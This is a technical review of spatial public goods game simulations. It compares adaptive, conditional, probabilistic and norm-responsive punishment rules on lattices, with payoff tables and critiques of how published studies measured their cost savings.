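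At r = 3.8, steady punishers eliminated defectors at a fine of 0.326 and a cost of 0.1, which gives a cost-to-fine ratio α of 0.31. There is no comparable adaptive result because Perc and Szolnoki's diagrams cover only ratios of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. One could read steady results for a fixed α along a slanted line through the origin of the older diagrams, but those diagrams cover only a few synergy factors, while the adaptive ones vary the synergy factor continuously.

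### What the fines cost in total

Perc and Szolnoki describe the population's total spending on adaptive punishment as negligible but give no figure. Some of the costs can be calculated from the rule.

At r = 2.8, α = 1 and Δ = 7.4, a single takeover on a straight border makes eight cooperators react. Together they impose 44 fines per round, which lower their own total payoff by 81.4 and the defectors' by the same amount. Each cooperator's contributions raise the population's total payoff by 9 per round, so one round of reaction to one takeover cancels what about 18 cooperators add in a round.

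Steady punishers on the same border pay 14.8 per round for each site along it, whether or not anyone attacks. Adaptive punishment costs less when there is less than about one takeover still drawing fines for every five or six border sites. This looks likely at r = 2.8, because about 2% of front-row cooperators switch each round on a straight border without fines, and the fines from one takeover last at most two rounds. Adaptive punishers would therefore spend at most about a quarter as much as steady ones, not counting the further takeovers that a break in the line can provoke.

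At r = 1.7 the saving is much less certain. Without fines, defectors would take over about 23% of the front row in a single round, which is above the break-even rate. Fines hold the defectors back, but when the fines lapse, the defectors start advancing again. The border holds only because cooperators punish much of the time, so they might spend about as much as steady punishers would.

Spending is zero once the last defector has gone, and a large lattice with a short border between cooperators and defectors has few punishers for its size. "Negligible" may be accurate in those cases. Where cooperators and defectors coexist permanently, takeovers and fines never stop. Whether total spending stays small there depends on the length of the border, which Perc and Szolnoki do not report.

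### A fairer test

A better comparison would give both rules the same cost ratio and vary the steady fine separately, from well below Δ to several times Δ, since adaptive fines can reach those levels. It would include everything cooperators pay and everything defectors lose, from the first step until the last defector disappears, or per round if defectors survive. The two rules could then be compared at equal spending as well as at equal Δ. Both rules would need runs with and without cooperators who never punish, on lattices large enough that chance doesn't decide the result.

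The payoff formulas suggest what such a test might find. At α = 2, any steady fine makes a punisher do worse than a plain cooperator on a straight border, at a step and beside a gap, and a larger fine increases the disadvantage. Trying more levels would therefore probably not help steady punishers at r = 4.5. At α = 1, the fine makes no difference on a straight border or at a step, but a larger fine helps to close gaps, so the result at r = 2.8 could change with the level. At r = 1.7, steady punishers can already beat defectors, and the outcome depends mainly on the free-riders.

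The test would also need a control for punishing less often. Chen and colleagues studied a rule in which chance decides which cooperators punish in each group, with no memory or response to invasions. At r = 4, defectors won when every cooperator always punished and remained widespread when nobody did. When each cooperator punished with probability one half, cooperators eliminated the defectors. Cooperators who were not punishing at the time took most of the ground gained from defectors, but they could advance only near punishers.

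Relieving cooperators of the cost part of the time can therefore let them win where they would otherwise lose. Some of the adaptive rule's advantage might come from this relief rather than from its timing. Comparing it with random punishment at the same total cost would separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues got the best results with an intermediate fine and an intermediate frequency at each of the three synergy factors they mapped (3.6, 3.9 and 4.2), so the comparison would also need several settings.

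Comparing punishment rules at only a few combinations of cost and fine can be misleading, because a different rule may do better at other values. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* compares direct punishment, which fines neighbours, with indirect punishment, which fines only the neighbours of those neighbours, across a range of costs and fines on a square lattice. Indirect punishment did better when both cost and fine were low, the two did equally well when the cost was low and the fine high, and direct punishment did better when both were high.

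Testing several fixed levels of punishment is also feasible. *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies* simulated several classes of punishers on lattices of up to 600 by 600 players for up to a million steps. Those punishers share costs, however, so the results cannot replace a test of steady punishers who each bear the full cost.

### Later studies and other networks

No one appears to have independently repeated the three comparisons. The 2017 review by Perc and colleagues presents the original study's rough-border runs and phase diagrams again and adds no new simulations. Szolnoki and Perc ran the adaptive punishment rule again at other parameter values in their study of rewards, but compared it with rewarding, not steady punishment.

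Other researchers have mostly cited the result or changed the rule. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (2012) describes rare punishers protecting the boundary between cooperators and defectors, then considers a well-mixed population, where no such boundary exists. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2019) summarize later work as showing that adaptive punishment is good at promoting cooperation "or is even double edged". They use "adaptive punishment" more broadly, for punishers who react once the success or number of cooperators or defectors in a group crosses a threshold.

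Later rules usually respond to who is currently in the group, not to recent takeovers. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* put one such rule in direct competition with steady punishers and plain cooperators on the same lattice, and the rule needed a fine about 15% lower to eliminate defectors. The result supports the general idea that adjustable punishment can do better, although this rule has a different trigger.

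*Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) models a different kind of adjustment. Players could contribute any amount and punish anyone who contributed less than the punisher's own threshold. In a spatially structured population, strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment, which matches the penalty to the offence. This does not contradict the 2012 result, because graduated punishment depends on what the offender did and not on whether defection is spreading, but it does show that matching the penalty to circumstances isn't an advantage in itself.

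In the most recent extension, *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), learning agents adjust both how often and how hard they punish. They punished constant defectors and randomly behaving opponents often at first and spared cooperators. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, the weight of punishment was 1 for giving nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two levels of partial contribution, and 0 for contributing in full. The agents also punished less when their sanctions proved ineffective, an adjustment that the 2012 rule lacks. The agents are not placed on a lattice, so the study does not test whether adaptive fines smooth borders.

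Perc and Szolnoki reported adaptive punishment only on the square lattice, whereas Helbing and colleagues found that steady punishers also succeed on random networks. It is uncertain whether adaptive punishers would succeed there too, because their main advantage at r = 2.8 comes from straightening a border, and a randomly wired network has no straight borders. They would still fine new defectors, but the players who reacted to a takeover would share fewer groups with one another and with the new defector.

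A further problem arises in networks where a few players, called hubs, have very many neighbours. One takeover beside a hub would make all the cooperators around the hub start punishing, including many with no defector near them. *Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs* studies punishment on networks of this kind, but its punishers pay a fixed cost to impose a fixed fine. Research on institutions that punish, reviewed by Perc and colleagues, suggests that hubs in these networks should be punished more harshly than players with few neighbours if players compare total payoffs, and more mildly if they compare payoffs per neighbour. An adaptive rule with one Δ for everyone does not distinguish hubs from other players.

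## Punishing according to how many others punish

Under adaptive punishment, a cooperator's fines depend on whether defectors have recently spread. Conditional punishment instead bases fines on the other punishers, so a player fines heavily only in groups where many others punish too. Szolnoki and Perc simulated this rule in 2013, with the same lattice, groups of five and imitation rule as before. Plain cooperators, defectors, steady punishers and conditional punishers each start on a random quarter of the sites.

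### One group with one, two and four punishers

Let f and c again be the stated fine and cost, and let n be the total number of punishers of both kinds in a group. A steady punisher fines each defector f/4 at a cost of c/4. A conditional punisher fines each defector nf/16 at a cost of nc/16. Both pay c/f per unit of fine, so any difference in their success must come from where they punish and how heavily.

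Plain cooperators and steady punishers have the same payoffs as in the earlier models. If a group has N contributors, including S steady and K conditional punishers (so n = S + K), and N_D defectors, the other two payoffs are

- defector: rN/5 − S·f/4 − K·nf/16
- conditional punisher: rN/5 − 1 − N_D·nc/16

In Szolnoki and Perc's formulas, the conditional fine is proportional to the number of punishers, including the one imposing it, so a lone punisher fines at a quarter of full strength. They describe the fine, however, as proportional to the number of other punishers, which would mean a lone punisher fines nobody.

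The table shows a group that contains only defectors and one kind of punisher.

| Punishers in the group | Each defector's fine, conditional | Each defector's fine, steady | Each punisher's cost, conditional | Each punisher's cost, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (with 4 defectors) | 0.06f | 0.25f | 0.25c | c |
| 2 (with 3 defectors) | 0.25f | 0.5f | 0.38c | 0.75c |
| 4 (with 1 defector) | f | f | 0.25c | 0.25c |

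A lone conditional punisher bears only a quarter of the cost that a steady punisher does, but defectors lose almost nothing. Each punisher imposes a larger fine when another joins, so the total fine grows with the square of the number of punishers. With four punishers, conditional and steady punishment are identical.

### Which punishers survive

Szolnoki and Perc mapped which strategies survive at r = 3.8, where plain cooperators can barely coexist with defectors, and at r = 3.5, where they cannot. The table shows their results for a few fixed costs as the fine rises.

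| Synergy factor | Cost | Survivors as the fine rises |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.3 | cooperators + defectors → conditional punishers + defectors → steady punishers + defectors → steady punishers |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | cooperators + defectors → conditional punishers + defectors → conditional punishers |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | defectors → conditional punishers + defectors → steady punishers + defectors → steady punishers |
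| 3.5 | 0.56 | defectors → conditional punishers + defectors → steady punishers |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | defectors → conditional punishers + defectors → conditional punishers |

Steady punishers win where the cost of punishing is low relative to the fine, and conditional punishers win where it is high. At r = 3.8, the steady punishers' region ends at a fine of about 0.42 and a cost of about 0.56. At r = 3.5, it ends at about 0.53 and 0.63. Above those costs, steady punishers die out before defectors do. At still higher fines, defectors die out before either kind of punisher. Which kind wins is then random, as it is between steady punishers and plain cooperators.

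Conditional punishers also displace plain cooperators at smaller fines than steady punishers need in Helbing and colleagues' diagram for r = 3.8. Wherever one contributing strategy replaces another while defectors remain, the change is abrupt, because the two are in indirect territorial competition. At r = 3.5 no plain cooperators are left to compete, so the first punishers appear gradually.

### Cracks in the punishers' territory

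To see why conditional punishers survive at high costs, Szolnoki and Perc surrounded one block of each kind of punisher with defectors, at r = 3.5 with a fine of 0.58 and a cost of 0.9. The steady punishers kept defectors out of their block, but the block shrank until it vanished. Defectors spread through the conditional punishers' block in narrow lines, but the block still grew. By step 6,000, conditional punishers and defectors shared the lattice in a stable mixture.

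A possible explanation comes from the payoff formulas. The next table shows the net effect of punishment on a punisher's lead over a neighbouring defector at these values, if all nearby punishers follow the same rule. The last column gives the cost ratio below which steady punishment would help more.

| Position | Steady | Conditional | Steady better below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | −0.56 | −0.21 | 0.75 |
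| Step in the border | −0.80 | −0.04 | 0.5 |
| Beside a gap | −0.14 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Beside a crack one site wide | 0.68 | 0.58 | 2 |

Along the outer border, a punisher shares some groups with three or four defectors, and a conditional punisher fines only lightly in those. Inside the territory, most groups contain four punishers, so the two rules hardly differ, though steady punishers are slightly better at closing cracks. At this cost the outer border matters more. Steady punishers stop surviving at cost ratios of about 1.3 and 1.2, which lie between the values for the border and the value for the crack, roughly as one would expect if both kinds of contest affect the outcome.

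Cracks stay narrow because a defector earns most when it is surrounded by contributors. At r = 3.5, before fines and costs, a defector in a long crack one site wide earns 9.8 and the punisher beside it earns 8.3, so the crack tends to widen. Once a stretch of the crack is two sites wide, each defector there earns only 5.6 and the punisher beside it earns 7.6, so punishers are unlikely to copy the defectors. Fines and costs at the values above do not reverse either comparison. Szolnoki and Perc describe this as a sudden drop in the public good that halts the invasion. The defectors never quite disappear, however.

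A second run began with a mixed block of steady and conditional punishers, at r = 3.5, a fine of 0.37 and a cost of 0.4. The two types started to separate within about 100 steps, and by step 1,000 they held separate islands surrounded by defectors. The steady punishers eventually died out because the conditional punishers resisted defectors better. Without conditional punishers, steady punishers could have coexisted with defectors at these values.

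### Cooperation per unit of punishment cost

Szolnoki and Perc also tested each kind of punisher separately against plain cooperators and defectors, at r = 3.5 and a punishment cost of 0.4. They varied the fine between about 0.34 and 0.40, a range in which punishers coexist with defectors. Conditional punishers could survive at a smaller fine than steady punishers could, but as the fine rose, the share of steady punishers grew faster and soon exceeded that of conditional punishers.

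Szolnoki and Perc then divided the level of cooperation by the average cost of the punishment needed to maintain it. Conditional punishment was more efficient by this measure at almost every fine, except where the cost of punishing was very low. They conclude that conditional punishment always makes more sense when the cost of punishing matters.

That verdict depends on the measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steady punishers hold 80% of the lattice at an average cost of 0.2 per player, and conditional punishers hold 50% at a cost of 0.1. Dividing share by cost gives conditional punishers the higher efficiency, 5 against 4, but the population with steady punishers has the higher total payoff. At r = 3.5 each contributor adds 12.5 per round to that total, so the population with steady punishers earns about 3.75 more per player before punishment, and the extra costs and fines would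 take back only about 0.2. A ratio can be high for a rule that achieves little at very low cost, and this one also leaves out the fines that defectors pay. It is therefore a poor guide to which rule gives the highest total payoff, though it is a good one if punishment itself is the scarce resource.

### Waiting for others to start

Making punishment depend on how many others punish can also weaken it. *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* (Huang, Chen and Wang, 2018) studies players who punish at full strength if their group contains at least H steady punishers, and otherwise only contribute. These players pay 0.05 per group to observe the others, and all who punish share the cost of punishing.

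Huang and colleagues calculated what share of starting mixtures leads to cooperation in a well-mixed population with r = 3, a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.7. The share was 51.5% without the conditional strategy, 62.3% with it at H = 1, and 44.0% with it at H = 3. At H = 3, conditional players punish only when at least three steady punishers are present, so they are second-order free-riders most of the time.

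The pattern was the same on a 100 by 100 lattice at r = 2. With H = 1, plain cooperators and steady punishers took over. With H = 3, steady punishers averaged 15% of the population over 30 runs, compared with 33% without conditional punishers. Chance has a large effect on a lattice this small, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

At H = 1 the conditional punishers helped to remove the defectors but died out themselves, because they pay for observation even when there is nobody to punish. Szolnoki and Perc's conditional punishers learn for free how many others in the group are punishing, so their model may understate the strategy's cost. Their conditional punishers also count each other, whereas Huang and colleagues' punish only when steady punishers are there to start the punishment.

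### Taking turns

Chen and colleagues' 2014 model of probabilistic sharing also lightens the burden on punishers, by randomly selecting a share p of the cooperators in each group to punish defectors. If at least one is selected, every defector in the group pays a fine F, which does not increase with more punishers. The punishers split a cost equal to the total fines. A single punisher facing four defectors therefore pays 4F, while four punishers facing one defector pay F/4 each.

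The payoffs beside a gap in a straight border help explain the earlier runs at r = 4 and a fine of 2, in which cooperators won when each punished half the time and lost when all always punished. If everybody punishes, the cooperator beside the gap pays 5.6F, while the new defector loses only 4F. Most of the cooperator's cost, 4F, comes from the group centred on the defector opposite, where this cooperator is the only contributor. With p = 0.5, nobody punishes in that group half the time, and the cooperator's average cost falls to 3.4F. The new defector's average loss falls only to about 3.6F, because its other groups usually contain at least one punisher.

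Chen and colleagues estimated that when everybody punishes and r = 4, a fine becomes self-defeating at 4.8. In their simulation, defectors already won at a fine of 2, so the estimate is right about little more than the direction of the effect.

They next tested whether the roles have to rotate. Three runs at r = 3.6 and a fine of 1 started from the same pattern, with half the lattice cooperating:

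- With roles drawn at random in every group (p = 0.5), cooperators took the whole lattice.
- With permanent roles, so that players changed type only by imitation, defectors won.
- With cooperators and punishers swapping roles after every round, cooperators won again.

In the run with permanent roles, plain cooperators at first advanced into the defectors' area, but only close to punishers. Once the advance took them away from the punishers, defectors overran them. Random copying meanwhile sorted plain cooperators and punishers into separate areas. Separation helps steady punishers only where they can resist defectors on their own. Here neither type can, so separating them breaks up the only mixture that resists defectors.

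Chen and colleagues compare the result with Parrondo's paradox, in which a player who alternates between two losing games can win overall. They also suggest that the result may help explain why people share heavy work in shifts.

A well-mixed population gains much less from sharing. If x is the share of cooperators, their average lead over defectors is

−(1 − r/5) + F·[1 − (1 − px)⁴]·(2x − 1)/x.

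The bracket is the chance that a defector's group contains a punisher. The factor 2x − 1 appears because cooperators together pay what defectors together lose, so when cooperators are in the minority, each pays more than each defector loses. If r is less than 5, cooperators therefore can't win from below half the population, whatever the fine. Above half, they can win if F and p are large enough, and the population ends up with all cooperators or all defectors depending on where it starts. On a lattice, however, a cluster of cooperators can be in the majority locally even when cooperators are rare overall.

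### Six kinds of punisher against defectors

Probabilistic sharing gives all cooperators the same probability of punishing. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies in the spatial public goods game*, let that probability evolve. They kept the fine and the shared cost but divided the cooperators into six classes, C0 to C5, which punish with probability 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 respectively. Players copy each other's class. Defectors start on half the lattice, and the six classes split the rest equally. C0 players never punish, so they are second-order free-riders.

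At r = 3.5, cooperators as a whole survive when the fine exceeds 0.40 and fill the lattice from 0.42 upwards. At 0.42, C4 and C5 can each beat defectors alone, and C3 cannot. With all six classes present, however, C3 survives too. Chen and colleagues showed why with prepared starts on a 100 by 100 lattice:

- C5, starting on 8% of the sites, drove out the defectors.
- C3, starting with a majority, gradually lost to them.
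- C3 and C5 together, starting on half the sites, eliminated the defectors, and C3 ended with almost half the lattice.
- C2 and C5 together also eliminated them, but C2 died out first.

The difference is that C3 loses ground slowly enough for C5 to eliminate the defectors first, while C2 does not. At high fines, even C0 keeps a considerable share, although it would die out at once if it faced defectors alone. Stronger punishers thus save weaker ones and free-riders by eliminating the defectors quickly. Once the defectors are gone, only chance decides among the classes.

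At r = 4.0, where plain cooperators can survive without help, cooperators fill the whole lattice at fines above 0.25. Near a fine of 0.2 they coexist with defectors, and C3 is the only class left, although other classes could have coexisted with defectors on their own. C3 is the most effective class there but cannot eliminate the defectors, so selection continues until the other classes die out. At higher fines, C3 eliminates the defectors before this happens, so several classes survive.

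In this contest, selection therefore favours moderate punishment, at 60% of opportunities, over both constant punishment and none, but only where defectors persist. Survival in such a simulation is also limited evidence that a rule is best, since a class can last because another class punished the defectors.

### How these rules differ from a response to invasion

Perc and colleagues describe cost sharing as closely related to adaptive punishment. Both reduce the cost to cooperators at the front, but they respond to different things.

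When a cooperator becomes a defector, conditional punishment weakens in that group, while adaptive punishment strengthens. In a group of four conditional punishers and one defector, if one punisher becomes a defector, the remaining three each fine less, and the total fine on each defector falls from f to 0.56f. Under Perc and Szolnoki's adaptive rule, the three remaining cooperators would each raise π by one. If every π had been 1, the fine on each defector would rise from Δ to 1.5Δ.

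The costs also differ on a quiet border, where defectors are present but not advancing. In the front row of a straight border, a conditional punisher pays c per round and a steady one pays 1.75c, while an adaptive cooperator soon pays nothing. Cooperators under probabilistic sharing keep paying whether or not the border is under attack, because chance alone determines who punishes.

Conditional punishers immediately fine a lone defector that appears among them 5f in total, as steady punishers would, whereas adaptive punishers do not fine it until a neighbour has copied its strategy.

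The rules also differ in where punishers come from. Conditional punishers, like steady ones, must be on the lattice from the start. They fine lightly when alone, which reduces the cost of being rare but doesn't make rarity profitable. They don't need the costly signals that Boyd and colleagues' punishers exchange before acting, but they also have no quorum below which they avoid the whole cost of punishing.

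None of these studies tested its rule against adaptive punishment, so it is unknown which would win on a shared lattice. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* keeps the equal cost ratio of conditional punishment but makes the fine depend on how many group members contribute.

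## Punishing harder where cooperation is strong or where it is weak

Conditional punishers set their fines by counting the other punishers in their group. Punishers could instead count everyone who contributes, and punish harder either where most members contribute or where most defect. Hsuan-Wei Lee, Colin Cleveland and Attila Szolnoki simulated both policies in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*.

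### Two rules for doubling the fine

The lattice holds plain cooperators, defectors, steady punishers and norm-responsive punishers. Norm-responsive punishers fine every defector in their groups, but in some groups they double both the fine and its cost. They do this in groups with at least three contributors out of five, counting themselves, in Model 1, and in groups with only one or two in Model 2. Each norm-responsive punisher decides separately for each of its five groups.

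Let β be the ordinary fine per defector and γ its cost. If a group has N contributors, including S steady and R norm-responsive punishers, and N_D defectors, the payoffs are

- plain cooperator: rN/5 − 1
- defector: rN/5 − β(S + mR)
- steady punisher: rN/5 − 1 − γN_D
- norm-responsive punisher: rN/5 − 1 − mγN_D

where m is 2 in the groups that call for doubling and 1 elsewhere. Both kinds of punisher pay γ/β per unit of fine. Lee and colleagues did not divide fines and costs by four, as the earlier lattice models do, so a fine of 0.46 here equals a stated fine of 1.84 there, and a cost of 0.4 equals 1.6. They also used K = 0.1 instead of 0.5, which makes players copy higher earners more reliably.

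### The fines at which defectors lose control

The main experiment used r = 2.5, where cooperators cannot survive without punishment, and a cost of 0.4. Lee and colleagues raised the fine from 0.40 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01 on a lattice of 1,200 by 1,200 players. They averaged 30 runs of 100,000 Monte Carlo steps at each value.

In Model 1, defectors occupied the whole lattice until the fine reached about 0.46. Just above that value, norm-responsive punishers jumped from almost nothing to about 80% of the population, and defectors fell below 20%. The norm-responsive share peaked at a fine near 0.51, then declined as steady punishers and plain cooperators became more common, though steady punishers never outnumbered norm-responsive punishers.

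In Model 2, defectors dominated until the fine reached about 0.54. Steady punishers then took over, and norm-responsive punishers survived at only about 1% of the population at the largest fines.

Starting the lattice as blocks of 20 by 20 players with the same strategy lowered one of these thresholds, the one in Model 2, to about 0.51. The blocks have straight borders, unlike the disordered ones of a random start, so Lee and colleagues infer that part of the gap between the models comes from borders roughening by chance. Rare mutations, at one per million updates (about 1.4 per step on this lattice), did not change the thresholds or final shares reached from a random start. Model 1 also kept its advantage at noise levels from 0.05 to 0.5.

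Lee and colleagues also mapped the outcomes for other costs and fines on a 600 by 600 lattice. At r = 2.5, Model 1 kept its advantage up to a cost of about 0.7, above which everyone defected in both models. They attribute this limit to punishers no longer being able to fund sanctions, but players in this game have no budget that could run out. At a fixed cost, a larger fine always increases the punishers' lead over defectors, so the limit may depend on the range of fines in the diagram.

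### Why doubling pays only where contributors are in the majority

Punishing costs more when a group has more defectors, and each defector loses more when the group has more punishers. The table shows both amounts for one group at a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4, if every contributor punishes at the ordinary strength.

| Punishers in the group | Each defector loses | Each punisher pays | Change in the punishers' lead |
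|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | +1.6 |

Doubling the fine and the cost doubles every number in the table, so it helps punishers in groups of three or four and hurts them in groups of one or two. Model 1 divides the groups at the same point. At these values, Model 2 doubles punishment only in groups of one or two, where punishers would do better to punish less.

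The best dividing line depends on the ratio of the cost of punishing to the fine. Two punishers do better than three defectors if the cost is below two thirds of the fine, and three punishers do worse than two defectors if the cost is more than one and a half times the fine. The cost in Lee and colleagues' main experiment lies between these limits.

Players compare total payoffs from five groups, so the effect on a border depends on the border's shape. The next table gives a punisher's payoff lead over a neighbouring defector at r = 2.5, with the same fine and cost, if all the punishers nearby follow the same rule. The third column is for a steady punisher who always fines at double strength.

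| Position | No punishment | Steady | Steady, doubled | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Step in the border | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −2.8 |
| Beside a gap, against the new defector | −3.5 | −0.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 | −2.2 |
| One site ahead of the border, against a defector beside it | −3.5 | −4.2 | −4.9 | −2.2 | −6.9 |

At K = 0.1, a defector is almost certain to copy a punisher who earns just 0.8 more, so which of them earns more matters more than the size of the difference. Only Model 1 lets punishers earn more than defectors at a step, where borders usually move. It also does better than doubled steady punishment in all four positions, so its advantage comes from both where the extra fines fall and how many there are. Model 2 does worse than ordinary steady punishment in every position, and worst for a punisher who has moved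 ahead of the others.

Under Model 1, the calculated lead at a step turns positive at a fine of about 0.45, close to the simulated threshold of 0.46. The agreement must be partly luck, because the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.65 for steady punishers, who took over at 0.54 in Model 2.

Punishing harder is wasteful deep inside defector territory. At the ordinary strength, a lone punisher there pays 8 per round, and each of its four neighbours loses 1. Doubling the strength costs the punisher another 8 and takes 1 more from each neighbour.

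Lee and colleagues describe the norm-responsive punishers of Model 1 as saving their resources among defectors and spending them at the border, which is true only in comparison with Model 2. In Model 1, a norm-responsive punisher pays the same as a steady punisher in groups with one or two contributors and twice as much in other groups. On a straight border, it spends 4.0 per round, compared with 2.8 for the steady punisher. Steady punishers who share groups with norm-responsive ones are therefore partial second-order free-riders, because they pay half as much for the same protection.

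This may explain the result of a run that started with four horizontal stripes, one for each strategy, at a fine of 0.5. In Model 1 the defectors disappeared, but steady punishers finished with 49.5% of the lattice, norm-responsive punishers with 43%, and plain cooperators with the remaining 7.5%.

### What the 15% saving compares

Lee and colleagues report in their abstract that norm-responsive punishment eliminates defectors at fines 15% lower than uniform enforcement needs. The figure comes from comparing the thresholds above, 0.46 and 0.54. But 0.54 is the threshold of Model 2, which is not uniform enforcement, because both models include steady and norm-responsive punishers. The models differ only in where the norm-responsive punishers double their fines. Lee and colleagues report no run in which steady punishers face defectors and plain cooperators with no norm-responsive punishers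 present.

Model 2 may still be a fair stand-in for steady punishers alone. Its norm-responsive punishers do worse than steady ones in every position in the table, so they should die out early and leave only steady punishers against the defectors. This is roughly what happened in the striped run of Model 2 at a fine of 0.5. The norm-responsive punishers died out, the steady punishers could not stop the defectors from spreading, and everyone was defecting before step 3,000. Steady punishers alone would therefore probably need a fine above 0.5 to stop the defectors at these values.

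The size of the saving is less certain. Norm-responsive punishers occupy a quarter of the sites at the start of Model 2, and their early failure could weaken the steady punishers or help them by hurting defectors first. From the block start, the threshold of 0.51 would reduce the saving to about 10% if Model 1's threshold stayed at 0.46. The missing run would resolve this uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues have published their code.

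The wording of the claim also goes beyond the measurement in other ways:

- At 0.46 defectors lose control of the lattice but do not vanish, since up to a fifth of the players still defect just above that fine. The gap between the fines that remove them completely could be different.
- The 0.46 is the ordinary fine. In groups with a majority of contributors, norm-responsive punishers in Model 1 take 0.92 from each defector, more than steady punishers take at 0.54. A defector who has just broken into a straight border loses 12.0 per round under Model 1 at its threshold, and would lose 7.0 to steady punishers at 0.54.
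- Lee and colleagues suggest that institutions could cut enforcement costs by 15%. They kept the cost of a fine at 0.4 and measured how large the fine had to be. They did not add up what punishers spent, so the experiment doesn't show a saving in cost.

They also state that the 15% saving holds across the whole range of costs and fines, and elsewhere that it is between 10% and 20%. The diagrams behind these figures use steps of 0.05, so for a fine near 0.5, a saving of 10% to 20% is only one or two steps.

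### The runs at r = 4

At r = 4, cooperators and defectors coexist without punishment, and Lee and colleagues report that the gap between the two models narrows. When fines are above the range where plain cooperators and defectors share the lattice, norm-responsive punishers sometimes dominate in Model 1, and steady punishers dominate almost everywhere in Model 2.

They illustrate this with four runs on a 200 by 200 lattice, with a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9. Their descriptions of how these runs ended don't match the final shares in the captions.

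| Run | Described in the text | Final shares in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, Model 1 | 49% defectors, 50% plain cooperators, 0.4% norm-responsive punishers | 45%, 50% and 4.3% |
| Stripes, Model 2 | Defectors nearly everywhere, with small patches of cooperators | 49% defectors, 51% plain cooperators |
| Random, Model 1 | Mostly cooperators, with a few norm-responsive punishers removing the remaining defectors | 48% defectors, 51% plain cooperators, 0.6% norm-responsive punishers |
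| Random, Model 2 | Almost only cooperators | 49% defectors, 51% plain cooperators |

The captions are more believable, because they give all four runs the mixture expected if punishers died out. Punishing costs 1.8 times the fine here. On a straight border, a plain cooperator earns 3.8 more than the defector opposite, a steady punisher earns 1.0 more, and Model 1's norm-responsive punisher earns 0.3 more. Plain cooperators should therefore displace both kinds of punisher through indirect territorial competition. At this cost ratio, doubling punishment in a group with three contributors also reduces the punishers' lead, so Model 1's dividing line is in the wrong place.

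If the captions are right, norm-responsive punishment made almost no difference in these runs, so they do not support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that it remains useful where cooperators can survive unaided.

### The level of cooperation and its trend

Norm-responsive punishers respond to the current level of cooperation in a group. Under Perc and Szolnoki's adaptive rule, cooperators respond to its trend, raising their fines when defectors take over a cooperator nearby. Both rules still lead to heavy fines in much the same places, along the borders between cooperators and defectors. Groups with both a majority of contributors and someone to fine exist only there, and a takeover requires a cooperator and a defector to be neighbors.

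The two rules differ most on a border where no one is changing strategy. At the values above, norm-responsive punishers there keep paying 4.0 per round, while adaptive cooperators soon pay nothing. Norm-responsive punishers also respond the same way to a group of three contributors and two defectors whether it has just lost a contributor or just gained one. A defector who copies a norm-responsive punisher starts paying immediately, whereas a new cooperator under the adaptive rule begins with no punishing activity.

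Norm-responsive punishers have an advantage over adaptive cooperators when a single defector appears in their territory. In Model 1 at a fine of 0.5, norm-responsive punishers take 20 from the defector in the first round, while adaptive cooperators start punishing only after it has taken over a neighbour.

Model 1 also avoids an error that the adaptive rule allows. Suppose two neighbouring cooperators are surrounded by defectors and one of them switches. The remaining cooperator raises its π to 1 and starts to fine everyone around it. In Perc and Szolnoki's example with r = 2.8, it would pay 37 per round while each neighbouring defector lost 3.7. Model 2 also makes the mistake of escalating punishment where defectors are in the majority. This error may help explain why adaptive cooperators came close to defeat early in the run at r = 4.5. Most takeovers along an established border don't cause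 this problem, because eight or more cooperators are usually near enough to react together.

No one appears to have run the two rules on the same lattice, or tested a rule that raises fines after a takeover only in groups where contributors still have a majority. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025) vary the strength of punishment with the share of cooperators in the whole population, which does not show where the borders are.

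### Punishing hardest where defection is commonest

When enforcers are ordinary players who pay for each fine, the results for Model 2 count against concentrating enforcement where offences are most frequent, because enforcers are fewest there and face the highest costs. The objection may not apply to other enforcers, depending on who pays and how.

An institution with a fixed budget faces a similar problem. In *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015), the institution has 5δ for every group of five, which it can divide among the contributors as rewards or among the defectors as fines. In a group with one contributor and four defectors, the reward would be 5δ and each fine 1.25δ. With four contributors and one defector, each reward would be 1.25δ and the fine 5δ. If rewards and fines are equally effective per unit spent, the best policy is to reward while fewer than half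 the players contribute and to punish once more than half do. If fines are more effective, the switch should come earlier.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a 100 by 100 lattice at r = 2, starting from a single cooperator and letting the institution respond to each neighbourhood separately. With δ = 0.22, the combined policy got everyone to contribute. Rewards alone at the same δ left cooperators and defectors mixed, and the example in which fines alone succeeded used a δ of 0.75. Fines became useful once rewards had built up local majorities, then turned scattered patches of cooperators into solid, growing areas. This supports the threshold in Model 1 and adds the alternative of rewarding the few contributors in places where defectors are in the majority.

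Rewards can also go mainly to the border between cooperators and defectors. *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues) studies an outside sponsor who pays cooperators on a 100 by 100 lattice, where each player plays the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Paying every cooperator and paying only those with at least one defecting neighbour both led to full cooperation. With noisy imitation, paying every cooperator cost about 2.1 million in total, while paying only those at the border cost about 220,000 because cooperators in the interior received nothing.

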